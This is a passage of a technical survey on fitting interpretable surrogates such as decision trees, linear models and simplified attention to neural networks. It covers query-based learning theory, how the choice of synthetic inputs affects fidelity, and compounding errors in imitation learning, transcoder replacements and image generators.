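Learning theory gives some guarantees when the network computes exactly the same function as some small decision tree. For a tree of depth d over n yes-or-no features, *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes an algorithm that recovers the whole function, with high probability, from on the order of 2⁶ᵈ × n queries. For depth 4 and 60 features, that is about a billion queries, up to a constant factor. At a million queries a second, a billion would take 17 minutes, while querying every possible input would take more than 36,000 years. The recovered function agrees with the network everywhere, so no change in the inputs can reduce its fidelity.

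However, this algorithm returns a polynomial, which may be hard to read. Finding a small decision tree is a harder problem. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a tree as small as the smallest exact one, unless efficient algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to have none. The result applies when the input distribution can be arbitrary, even if the tree may disagree with the source on a small constant share of inputs. It also holds if the algorithm receives a full description of the source, so the obstacle is computation, not missing information. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to algorithms that may return a tree larger by any constant factor.

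The problem is easier when every combination of feature values is equally likely. For that case, *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a query algorithm that returns a tree in time n^O(log log n). *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a lower bound of n^Ω(log n) for a broad class of methods that learn from random examples. With 65,536 features, log n is 16 and log log n is 4 (in base 2), so the exponents differ considerably. The query algorithm also works when the source isn't a tree, and then finds a tree nearly as good as the best one of a given size.

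These algorithms differ from the ones people normally use to grow trees. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Soltani Moakhar, Ghahremani et al., 2026) analyses a greedy method closer to common practice, for any distribution in which the features are independent. At each step, the method splits on the feature with the most *influence*, which is the probability that redrawing that feature's value changes the output. Queries make influence easy to estimate, because the algorithm can change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Influence reveals relationships that ordinary splitting criteria miss. For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither alone predicts the output, but changing either one always reverses it.

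Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the resulting tree that doesn't depend on the number of features, but the limit is very loose for practical purposes. For a balanced source tree with 16 leaves and a surrogate that may disagree with it on 5% of inputs, the limit is about 6 × 10²⁷ leaves.

Usually no small tree matches a trained network exactly, and the theoretical guarantees are then weaker. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* cites a result by Feldman that queries can speed up the search for a nearly best surrogate when the input distribution is known, but not when the method must work for every distribution.

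### What unlimited queries cannot fix

Suppose the network outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and inputs are spread evenly over the square where both features range from 0 to 1. The network's boundary is diagonal, but a tree with single-feature tests can divide the square only along horizontal and vertical lines. A tree that cuts the square into eight equal vertical strips and splits each once, at the best height, has 16 leaves and disagrees with the network on 3.1% of inputs. Doubling the number of strips halves the disagreement, but no finite tree removes it. If the 16-leaf tree is then evaluated only on inputs very close to the diagonal, its fidelity falls to about 50%, even if unlimited queries have shown the analyst exactly where the boundary lies.

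Some of Craven's results suggest similar limits in practice. The networks that recognised promoters gave substantial weight to many of their 57 features, and larger trees did not raise fidelity much. Another network predicted changes in the dollar-German mark exchange rate. The tree's first test brought fidelity on up-or-down predictions to nearly 80%, and up to 30 more tests added almost nothing. Craven attributes this to the network's predictions clustering around zero, so that its output switched between "up" and "down" too often for the tree to follow.

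Querying the network beyond the observed range only moves the point where a tree's output becomes flat. Suppose the analyst queries the earlier network, which computes 2x, up to x = 20 instead of 10, and refits a tree with ten leaves of equal width. The last leaf then starts at 18 instead of 9, but the maximum error within the queried range doubles from 1 to 2.

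## Which synthetic inputs are worth querying

An analyst can query a network on any input, but a small surrogate can't match it on all of them. If the queries stay close to the existing data, the analyst doesn't learn how the network behaves elsewhere. Querying farther away reveals this, but a surrogate such as a small decision tree may then use up its few splits matching the network on inputs that never occur.

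### One small tree, two sets of queries

Suppose a lender's network uses only income, and its applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. The network predicts high risk below 40,000, low risk from 40,000 to 400,000, high risk from 400,000 to 700,000, and low risk above that. The training data contained no incomes over 100,000, so the switches at 400,000 and 700,000 are accidents of training. An analyst wants a surrogate tree with at most two tests.

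If the queries cover incomes up to 100,000, a single test at 40,000 matches the network on all of them. If they are spread evenly up to 1 million, the best tree tests income at 400,000 and 700,000, because ignoring the change at 40,000 makes it differ from the network on only 4% of the queries.

| Range of queries used for fitting | Fidelity up to 100,000 | Fidelity up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
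| Up to 100,000 | 100% | 70% |
| Up to 1 million | 60% | 96% |

The second tree classifies every actual applicant as low risk, yet its fidelity on its own queries is 96%. Mixing the two sets of queries helps only until the wide set supplies more than about 61% of them. Beyond that, the best tree with two tests is again the second one, which misclassifies 40% of actual applicants. A third test would remove the conflict by letting the tree match the network over the whole range.

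### Networks whose training data are unavailable

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data*, found a similar failure on real records. They studied networks whose training data is confidential, so an outside analyst has to invent the queries. One network predicted whether credit card clients in Taiwan would default. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial clients, drawing each of the 23 features from a randomly chosen type of distribution, and fitted a tree at most three levels deep to the network's labels. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the artificial clients and 25.3% on real ones.

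Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) examine this tree further in the journal version of the paper. The tree first split clients by whether their payment in one earlier month exceeded 373,000 Taiwan dollars, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Another 29,928 clients ended up in a single leaf, which predicted default. Because the tree predicted default for all but 7 clients, its fidelity implies that the network predicted default for only about a quarter of clients. A surrogate that always predicted "no default" would have had a fidelity of about 75%.

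Across eight data sets, mostly medical and financial, increasing the number of queries of the same kind beyond 10,000 barely raised fidelity.

Their remedy, the *I-Net*, is a second neural network that takes the source network's weights as input and outputs a surrogate tree without querying the source network. To train it, they generated thousands of artificial data sets and trained a small network on each. They then adjusted the I-Net until the tree it produced for each network agreed with that network on the network's own training data. The idea is that a network's weights contain information about where its training data lay, so the I-Net can learn to place a tree's tests there.

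The researchers also tried *soft trees*, which assign a probability to each branch instead of making a firm yes-or-no choice. These are the average fidelities on real data:

| Surrogate | I-Net | Best way of inventing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| Soft tree, one feature per test | 82.3% | 51.0% |
| Soft tree, all features in every test | 92.1% | 82.8% |

The gap was smallest for the most complex surrogate. Marton and colleagues suggest that a complex surrogate is less likely to neglect an important region, just as a third test would help the lender's tree. The 51.0% may partly reflect a problem with the fitting algorithm, which they had adapted for this kind of tree. On one set of loan records, its trees scored 13.1% in every trial with all three methods of generating queries.

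In the credit card case, the I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8%, only about one point better than always predicting "no default". Its advantage was clearer on one set of breast cancer records, where it scored 97.1%, compared with 83.6% for the best invented queries. On heart disease records it did worse than the best invented queries, with 73.3% against 85.7%.

An I-Net still depends on a choice of distribution, but researchers make that choice earlier, when they generate its training data. An older version, trained only on uniformly distributed data, averaged 50.7% with ordinary trees. In the comparison, the competing methods also had no information about the real data. It therefore shows how arbitrary queries hurt surrogates, but provides little evidence about methods such as Trepan that first estimate where the data lie.

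In an artificial example with two features, the I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 99.8%, while trees fitted to synthetic inputs reached 36.2% at most. The other trees modelled a large region with few or no training inputs, which the I-Net's tree left out. Marton and colleagues defend this omission, arguing that a network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs matters less. But if the inputs later shifted into that region, the I-Net's tree could become the worse surrogate.

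### Poor agreement close to the explained input

Queries can be too spread out even when a surrogate has to explain only one prediction. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the network had learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and Burger picked 50 inputs for which it gave a probability close to 50%. Around each one, Burger drew 3,000 random inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, fitted a logistic model to the network's labels, and tested it on 4,500 more inputs from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between these surrogates and the network was 0.109 close to the explained inputs, about twice the 0.054 measured over the whole neighbourhoods.

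Only 4.3% of the test inputs were within 0.3 of the input being explained, while 78.3% were at least 0.7 away, so the overall mean squared difference mainly reflects distant inputs. For those inputs, it was only 0.044.

Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant prediction, the network's average output on the fitting inputs:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared difference from the network) / (constant's mean squared difference from the network)

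Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.258 within 0.3 of the explained inputs. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave about 50%, the surrogate typically gave about 31% or 69%. Fitting to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

A logistic model has a straight boundary, so it cannot match the curved one a network needs to separate two crescents. Drawing the queries from a smaller neighbourhood would probably improve agreement near its centre and worsen agreement farther out, but Burger did not vary the neighbourhood's width in this experiment.

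### Impossible inputs and unlikely ones

Some synthetic inputs are impossible, such as a person with a negative age. Others are possible but rare, such as a low earner who pays very high rent. Burger's second experiment measured the two problems separately.

Burger studied unlikely inputs using records of breast tumours, in which radius and perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. When random noise was added to the two features independently, 66.4% of the results were unusually far from any real record, by a standard that about 10% of real records would also fail. Noise with the same correlations as the data reduced this to 11.7%. Preserving the correlation hardly mattered for radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated; the share was 7.5% with independent noise and 7.3% with correlated noise.

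To test how often noise produces impossible inputs, Burger generated 5,000 variations on each of 250 people, using five numerical features from the Adult data set of US census records. Independent noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of cases, and correlated noise did so in 73.2%. Most violations were negative values for capital gains or capital losses, which the data set records as separate non-negative amounts. If a person has zero for both, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so independent noise makes at least one negative 75% of the time.

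Resampling whole records from each person's 150 nearest neighbours produced no violations. However, it also produces no new combinations of values.

Neither figure measures how closely a surrogate will match the network. A tree fitted to synthetic people with negative capital gains could still match it on real people if the tree had enough tests, but a small tree might use one of its tests to separate negative values from positive ones, leaving fewer to distinguish between real people.

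### Different weights with similar fidelity

Burger's third experiment changed the sampling method and kept everything else the same. The source model was a random forest trained on six Adult features, and LIME fitted a linear surrogate around each of 250 people. The baseline resampled whole records from a person's 150 nearest neighbours. Other versions shuffled some or all of the features among those records, which broke the correlations between them. The last version used LIME's own sampling method. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 nearest real people in a held-out set:

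| Sampling method | Mean squared difference from the forest | Change in weights from baseline | Most important feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (baseline) | 0.0064 | | |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
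| LIME's own method | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the features changed the most important feature for a fifth of the people but hardly affected agreement with the forest. Some of those changes in the most important feature come from sampling variation, since redrawing the records also changed it for 8% of people.

Despite near-identical fidelity, two linear models with different weights must disagree on some inputs, even if they agree on the 50 nearest neighbours. Shuffling values among similar people also creates few unusual inputs. A detector flagged 4.8% of the shuffled records as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real held-out records.

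LIME's own method produced inputs much farther from the data, with 35.9% of them flagged, and its surrogates matched the forest less well on real people. The capacity trade-off would predict this, but Burger warns that the method differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### The case for staying close to the data

Much of the argument about unusual queries comes from research on *feature attribution*, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the input features. Many attribution methods replace some of an input's values and measure how the output changes. These replacements can create combinations of values that never occur in the data.

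One objection is that a network's output on such inputs depends on the random seed used in training and the designer's modelling choices, as well as on what it learned from the data (*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, 2021). Two networks trained on the same loans could agree about ordinary applicants but disagree about 22-year-olds with two mortgages. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes errors in common importance measures to extrapolation, and proposes restricted ways of changing the inputs.

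Unusual queries also make deception possible. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a discriminatory model can exploit the difference between real and synthetic inputs to make the model's explanations look harmless. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, drew queries from generators fitted to the training data. Two of their three generators made LIME considerably harder to deceive on two data sets. They helped less on a third, possibly because its features include population shares that must add up to 1, and the generators probably failed to reproduce this relationship.

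An analyst who accepts these arguments should resample real records or fit a generator to them, and should measure fidelity on the same kind of input. The resulting surrogate describes the network's behavior on the population it already serves, but gives little assurance that it will still match the network if that population changes.

### The case for querying unusual inputs

Predicting a particular network's behaviour requires knowing what it does on unusual inputs, even if training with a different random seed would have led to different outputs. The lender runs one network, and an applicant with an unusual record will receive that network's output. A surrogate is also most useful on unusual inputs.

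Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to break the correlations between features or respect them depends on the purpose. They compared two versions of an attribution method, one for each approach. On loan data, they used each version to rank the features behind an applicant's predicted risk, then set the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the version that breaks correlations, because it gives credit only to features the model uses.

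In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that accounts for correlations found more of the 40, because it gave some of the credit to related genes that the model had left out. A surrogate is meant to describe the network, so its purpose is closer to that of the loan example.

On this view, the analyst should query the network on the kinds of inputs people will use the surrogate for, even if the original data contain nothing similar. If the lender is about to enter a region with cheap housing, the queries should include high earners with low rents.

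### Which relationships to preserve

Vidal and Ferry describe a middle course, requiring agreement only on plausible inputs. Plausibility depends on which relationships between features will still hold after the shift. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) notes that if a few hidden factors generate many features, real inputs must satisfy constraints that spliced inputs usually break. For example, body mass index is weight divided by height squared in every population, so a record that violates this formula is never worth querying. By contrast, the link between rent and income in one city may not hold in another.

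A generator fitted to the data can't distinguish rules that always hold from relationships that could change, since both appear as strong correlations. Someone who knows the subject has to list the rules. The analyst can then enforce them and let the other correlations vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that studies report such sampling choices alongside their explanations, because the results depend on them.

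The analyst must also decide how far to extend the queries. In the lender's case, spreading queries evenly up to 700,000 would not lower fidelity, because a tree with tests at 40,000 and 400,000 matches the network over that whole range. Once the queries extend past 740,000, the best tree with two tests no longer includes the one at 40,000, and its fidelity on actual applicants drops from 100% to 60%. An analyst who widens the range in stages and checks fidelity on real applicants at each stage would notice the drop, and could then stop widening the range or allow the tree a third test.

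## Errors that build up when a surrogate's output shapes its next input

Some surrogates change their own inputs, whereas the lender's applicants change for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. Suppose a network steers a car, and an analyst fits a decision tree to its choices so that engineers can see how it steers. Such a network is a *policy*, which takes the current *state*, such as the car's position and speed, and returns an action that affects the next state. Because the network drives well, the car is close to the middle of the lane in nearly all the fitting data. If the tree controls the car and steers the wrong way once, the car drifts toward the edge of the road. The tree has no fitting data there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

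Testing the tree on held-out states from the network's own driving can't reveal this problem. Errors build up in the same way when the tree never drives and is only used to predict where the network would take the car over the next minute, because each predicted action feeds into the next prediction.

### How one wrong action leads to more

Let e be the share of steps on the network's own path at which the tree would choose a different action, and let T be the number of steps. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. The probability that the tree departs from the network's path at all is at most eT, and if it does, the extra cost is at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

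eT × T = eT²

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives this quadratic growth for models that learn to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the growth is actually this fast on some tasks.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 wrong steps, so it does not rule out an error at every step. If the tree has a 1% chance of a first error at each step and never recovers from it, about 37 of the 100 steps are wrong on average. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, a second error can cancel the first, and the average is about 29. If errors had no effect on later states, the average would be 1.

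### Labelling the states that the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). It first fits a surrogate to states from the expert's own runs. It then runs the surrogate, records the action the expert would take in each state the surrogate reached, adds these examples to the data and refits. After many rounds, it keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. Like the query methods described earlier, DAgger requires labels for new inputs, but the surrogate's own mistakes determine which inputs get labeled.

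To see why this helps, let e now be the disagreement rate on the states that the surrogate itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the surrogate drives for the first few steps and the network drives the rest. Giving the surrogate one more step changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Extending the surrogate's turn one step at a time, from 0 steps to T, gives a total extra cost of at most

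u × e × T

If the network can quickly steer back to the middle of the lane, u is small. With u = 1, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 instead of 100. But if a single wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is eT² again.

The two values of e may also differ. A small tree might disagree with the network on 1% of states near the middle of the lane, but on 10% of the wider set that includes the edges, even after refitting. The second bound would then be 10. DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best surrogate in the family can match the expert on all the collected states, so DAgger doesn't remove errors caused by the surrogate's limited capacity.

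Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a linear controller learned to steer from a human player. When they trained the controller only on the human's laps, it fell off the track no less often with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the controllers imitated a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Controllers trained only on the program's runs often got stuck right against obstacles, a situation that those runs did not include.

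The effect was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model identified each word letter by letter and used its previous prediction as one of its inputs. Its accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which plain imitation fails. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with a suitable loss function, imitating a deterministic expert that applies the same policy at every step can avoid quadratic growth in error. This result requires the family of imitators to contain the expert's policy, and a family of small trees rarely contains a neural network. When the family lacks the expert's policy, errors can again grow with the length of the sequence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs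 at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this growth is avoidable in principle, but that efficient algorithms can only partly reduce it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, however long the expert's demonstrations are.

### VIPER

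Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, *VIPER*, works as follows:

1. Run the network in the first round, or the current tree in later rounds, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the reward the network expects from there, minus the reward it would expect after the worst possible action.
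4. Draw a sample of states in proportion to these weights, and fit a tree to it with CART.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the tree that performs best in validation.

VIPER's weights concentrate the tree's limited number of tests on states where a mistake can lose the most reward. If the worst action on an empty road lowers the expected reward from 100 to 98, that state has a weight of 2. If the worst action beside a cliff lowers it from 100 to 0, the weight is 100, so VIPER draws the cliff state 50 times as often as the road state. DAgger's guarantee assumes a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so VIPER has no formal guarantee.

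These were the results in 2018:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. On Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER.

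A surrogate can earn the same reward as the network and still have low fidelity. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy disagrees with the source in a single state on its path and receives no reward, while another disagrees in nearly every state and receives almost the maximum. VIPER's weights favour the second policy, which suits someone who needs a good controller but not someone who wants to read the tree to learn what the network does. The three-node tree for the pole has only one test, and its perfect score doesn't measure how often it chooses the network's action.

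The tree for simplified Pong also had a fault that the network lacked. Both played perfectly in test games, but a program that can check all starting positions found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Test games can easily miss such a case, since even 50 wins in a row rule out only loss rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected tree never loses. The proof covers only the tree, and they note that the network may have faults of its own.

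Later work found VIPER's trees less satisfactory as explanations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the trees are too deep for people to work through. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the source well. One response is to train a tree directly on the task, as *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. This may produce a better small controller, but the tree has no source network to explain.

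### From time steps to layers

A similar problem occurs in replacement models within a single calculation. Researchers usually fit each transcoder to activations (the numbers passed between layers) from the original network. When transcoders replace several layers, each transcoder after the first receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it.

Suppose each replaced layer adds an error of at most e when its input is correct, and that an error in its input changes its output by at most L times as much. After one layer the error is at most e. After two it is at most e + Le, because the second layer amplifies the first error and adds its own. After n layers, the bound is

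e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

For e = 0.01, L = 1.2 and n = 26, this is about 5.7. If the activations have a typical size of 1, the error could be several times larger than the activations. The result depends heavily on L. With L = 1, the errors simply add up to 0.26, and with L = 0.8 they never exceed 0.05.

This upper bound assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it can and that all the new errors point in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. With L = 1, their typical total would be about 0.01 × √26, or 0.05, instead of 0.26.

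### Training layers to work with each other's errors

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to make replaced layers work together. They started with a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. They replaced each of its MLP layers with the corresponding layer from an earlier version of the model, plus a small transcoder that imitates the difference between the two layers. Imitating this difference is easier than imitating a whole MLP layer.

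Part of the training used a *bridging loss*. Either the source or the replacement model runs up to a randomly chosen layer, the other model runs the remaining layers on the resulting activations, and the loss penalises any change in the final output. This trains the transcoders to take input from the source's earlier layers and produce output that its later layers can use.

When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging loss, the activations still closely matched the source's. But when they put transcoders into only some of the source's layers, the predicted probabilities for the next token diverged more than they had with the loss. The increase was largest when they replaced only the final layers. The first of those transcoders received exact activations from the source, but each later one received activations containing errors from the transcoders before it, which may explain part of the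 increase. Without the bridging loss, later transcoders may also learn to compensate for the errors of earlier ones, so that correct activations differ from the inputs they were trained on. A small error in the activations can also have a large effect on the output if it lies in certain directions.

With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always caused less divergence than replacing all of them, which suggests that large internal errors were not cancelling out by the end.

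A language model also adds each token it writes to its next input. On text written by the source, the most accurate replacement model's most likely token differed from the source's 9.2% of the time. At that rate, an answer of 4,000 tokens would contain hundreds of disagreements. Yet only 3.3% of the replacement's answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the source's, so most disagreements must have been recoverable.

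Longer answers broke down more often. A replacement model with fewer active features broke down in 2.4% of answers on a set of mathematics problems, where answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, and in 17.7% on competition problems, where they averaged about 13,000. If the risk per token were constant, the rate for the longer answers would be only about 8%. The competition problems are also harder, which may account for some of the difference.

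### Drift in generated images

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured the combined effect of replaced layers and repeated steps in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that starts from random noise and passes it through the same network four times, removing some of the noise each time. They replaced 32 MLP layers with transcoders, two in each of the first 16 blocks, and left the later blocks unchanged. They had fitted each transcoder separately to activations from the original generator.

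Individually, the transcoders for the image part of the network left between 4% and 30% of the variance in their layers' outputs unexplained, and those for the text part left about 1% or less. The researchers then generated images from 512 prompts with all 32 replacements in place and compared the final *latents*, the compressed form of each image before decoding, with those from the original network. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means the latents point in the same direction. The images kept their overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

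Unlike that comparison, another test by Mazur and colleagues separates accumulated error from the error that each layer adds, across the four steps. They added stored corrections that cancelled every transcoder's error for a given prompt, leaving only rounding differences. They then used this corrected version for one step and the original generator for the other three. The mean squared difference in the final latents was 0.00008 when the corrected version ran the last step and 0.025, about 300 times larger, when it ran the first, even though the original generator ran every later step. If the rounding errors start at about the same size in each case, every further step multiplies them by roughly 2.4 to 2.8.

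## Simplified transformers on unfamiliar structures

A surrogate can diverge from its network even when only one component is changed and no other layer introduces errors. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention layer of a small transformer, left the rest unchanged, and compared the two versions on familiar and unfamiliar strings of brackets.

The strings used 20 types of bracket, and every closing bracket had to match the most recent bracket still open. After ( [ { } ], for example, only the first bracket is open, so the next closing bracket must be ). The *nesting depth* is the number of brackets open at a given point, and it never exceeded 10 in the 200,000 training strings. The transformer read each string from left to right and predicted the next bracket. Its score counted only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets, so it had to use information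 from much earlier in the string.

The transformer had two layers, each with one *attention head*, a unit that computes its own pattern of attention. Its internal numbers resembled a solution other researchers had designed by hand. In that solution, the first head averages over all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The average at position t is the depth divided by t, so the MLP layer can recover the depth from it. The second head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In the example above, the depth after five brackets is 1, so the second head attends to the round bracket, which opened at depth 1.

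Friedman and colleagues define a string's *structure* as its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type. They tested the transformer on familiar structures with new combinations of bracket types, on new structures, and on strings nested up to 20 levels deep. Its accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% on the deeper strings.

### Three ways to simplify attention

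The second head computes a *query* and a *key* for each position, each a list of 32 numbers. It scores how well an earlier position matches the current one by multiplying the current query by the earlier key, number by number, and adding up the results. Softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in the three ways mentioned earlier. They compressed the keys and queries with *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions along which a set of lists varies most. They computed these directions from 1,000 training strings and kept only the strongest few. For *clustering*, they computed the cluster centres from the same keys and queries. *One-position attention*, which keeps only the best match, does not need to be fitted to data. It seemed a small change because transformers trained on this task usually put nearly all their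 attention on one position.

A surrogate that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original network on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures, the original was almost perfect, but the surrogate's predictions differed considerably. A surrogate made by clustering showed a similar gap. Anyone relying on either surrogate would have expected the network to generalise worse than it does.

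One-position attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original closely on new structures but not on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On these strings, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest score but also attended to other brackets, which could make its prediction wrong. One-position attention ignores the other brackets, so it doesn't reproduce this weakness.

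The gap on new structures exists partly because those strings are harder. The familiar structures all had at most 30 brackets, because long structures almost never repeat. Even 15 pairs of brackets can nest in about 9.7 million ways. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new structures. An ordinary random test set would therefore have revealed the problem with long strings. The figure of nearly 100% comes from an easy part of the fitting distribution. The deeper strings are a clearer case of distribution shift, since the training data contained nothing like them.

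### Weak features that matter

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified models keep the features with the largest variance and lose weaker ones that the network needs to generalise. One of the high-variance features was whether the depth is odd or even. Each bracket raises or lowers the depth by one, so odd and even depths alternate along the string. The bracket the second head needs is always at the same depth as the current position, so this feature rules out half the earlier positions.

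In a simple string, knowing only whether each bracket opened at an odd or even depth may be enough. After `( [ ]`, the depth is 1, and only the round bracket opened at an odd depth. After `( [ { } ]`, the depth is again 1, but the curly bracket opened at depth 3, which is also odd. A surrogate that kept only the odd-or-even feature could not distinguish the round bracket from the curly one. The errors on new structures fit this account, because the simplified models usually attended to a position that was too early by an even number of places. The shortcut fails on new structures, while the network's own method still works. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing interpretations in general with this kind of controlled shift.

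A low-variance feature can decide which key receives the most attention. Suppose each key and query has two numbers. The first is 6 or −6, depending on whether the depth is odd or even, and the second is 2 or −2 and separates depth 1 from depth 3. If both values of each number are equally common, their variances are 36 and 4, so keeping only the first preserves 90% of the variance. For a query of (6, 2), the correct key (6, 2) scores 40 and the wrong key (6, −2) scores 32. After softmax, the correct key gets 99.97% of the attention. Without the second number, both keys score 36 and each gets half.

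On the deeper strings, a surrogate with eight dimensions reproduced some of the network's mistakes. When either model was wrong at shallow depths, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. But the surrogate also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded.

This failure could come from missing information as well as limited capacity. The network may use extra directions for depths above 10, which would hardly vary in the 1,000 training strings used for the decomposition. If so, adding deeper strings to the fitting data might help. But a network can also represent a feature weakly when the data include it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that how strongly a network represents a feature depends on factors such as how hard the feature is to compute.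 *Representation biases* (2025) likewise describes features that carry much more variance than others with similar roles in the computation.

Variance is a poor guide to importance in larger language models too. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the 768 dimensions in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. In Mistral, a larger model, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted a late layer's output. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. Equal sensitivity can't fully explain the mismatch, because it would make the high-variance directions the most important.

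*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that steering GPT-2 along the eight directions with the most variance moved its output only a fifth as much as steering along random ones. Keeping only the top 32 directions of the final layer raised *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 29.3 to 269. Lower perplexity is better.

These experiments support Friedman and colleagues' claim that low-variance directions can matter. They don't test the other half of the explanation, that such directions matter more on unfamiliar inputs, because a surrogate with a perplexity of 269 already fails on ordinary text.

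Li and colleagues made every attention head in their bracket classifiers spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a surrogate with uniform attention would have looked almost perfect on them. On unfamiliar strings, accuracy changed substantially, rising in some models and falling in others. The correlation between the effects on the two kinds of string was only 0.24. The researchers suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms that can compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

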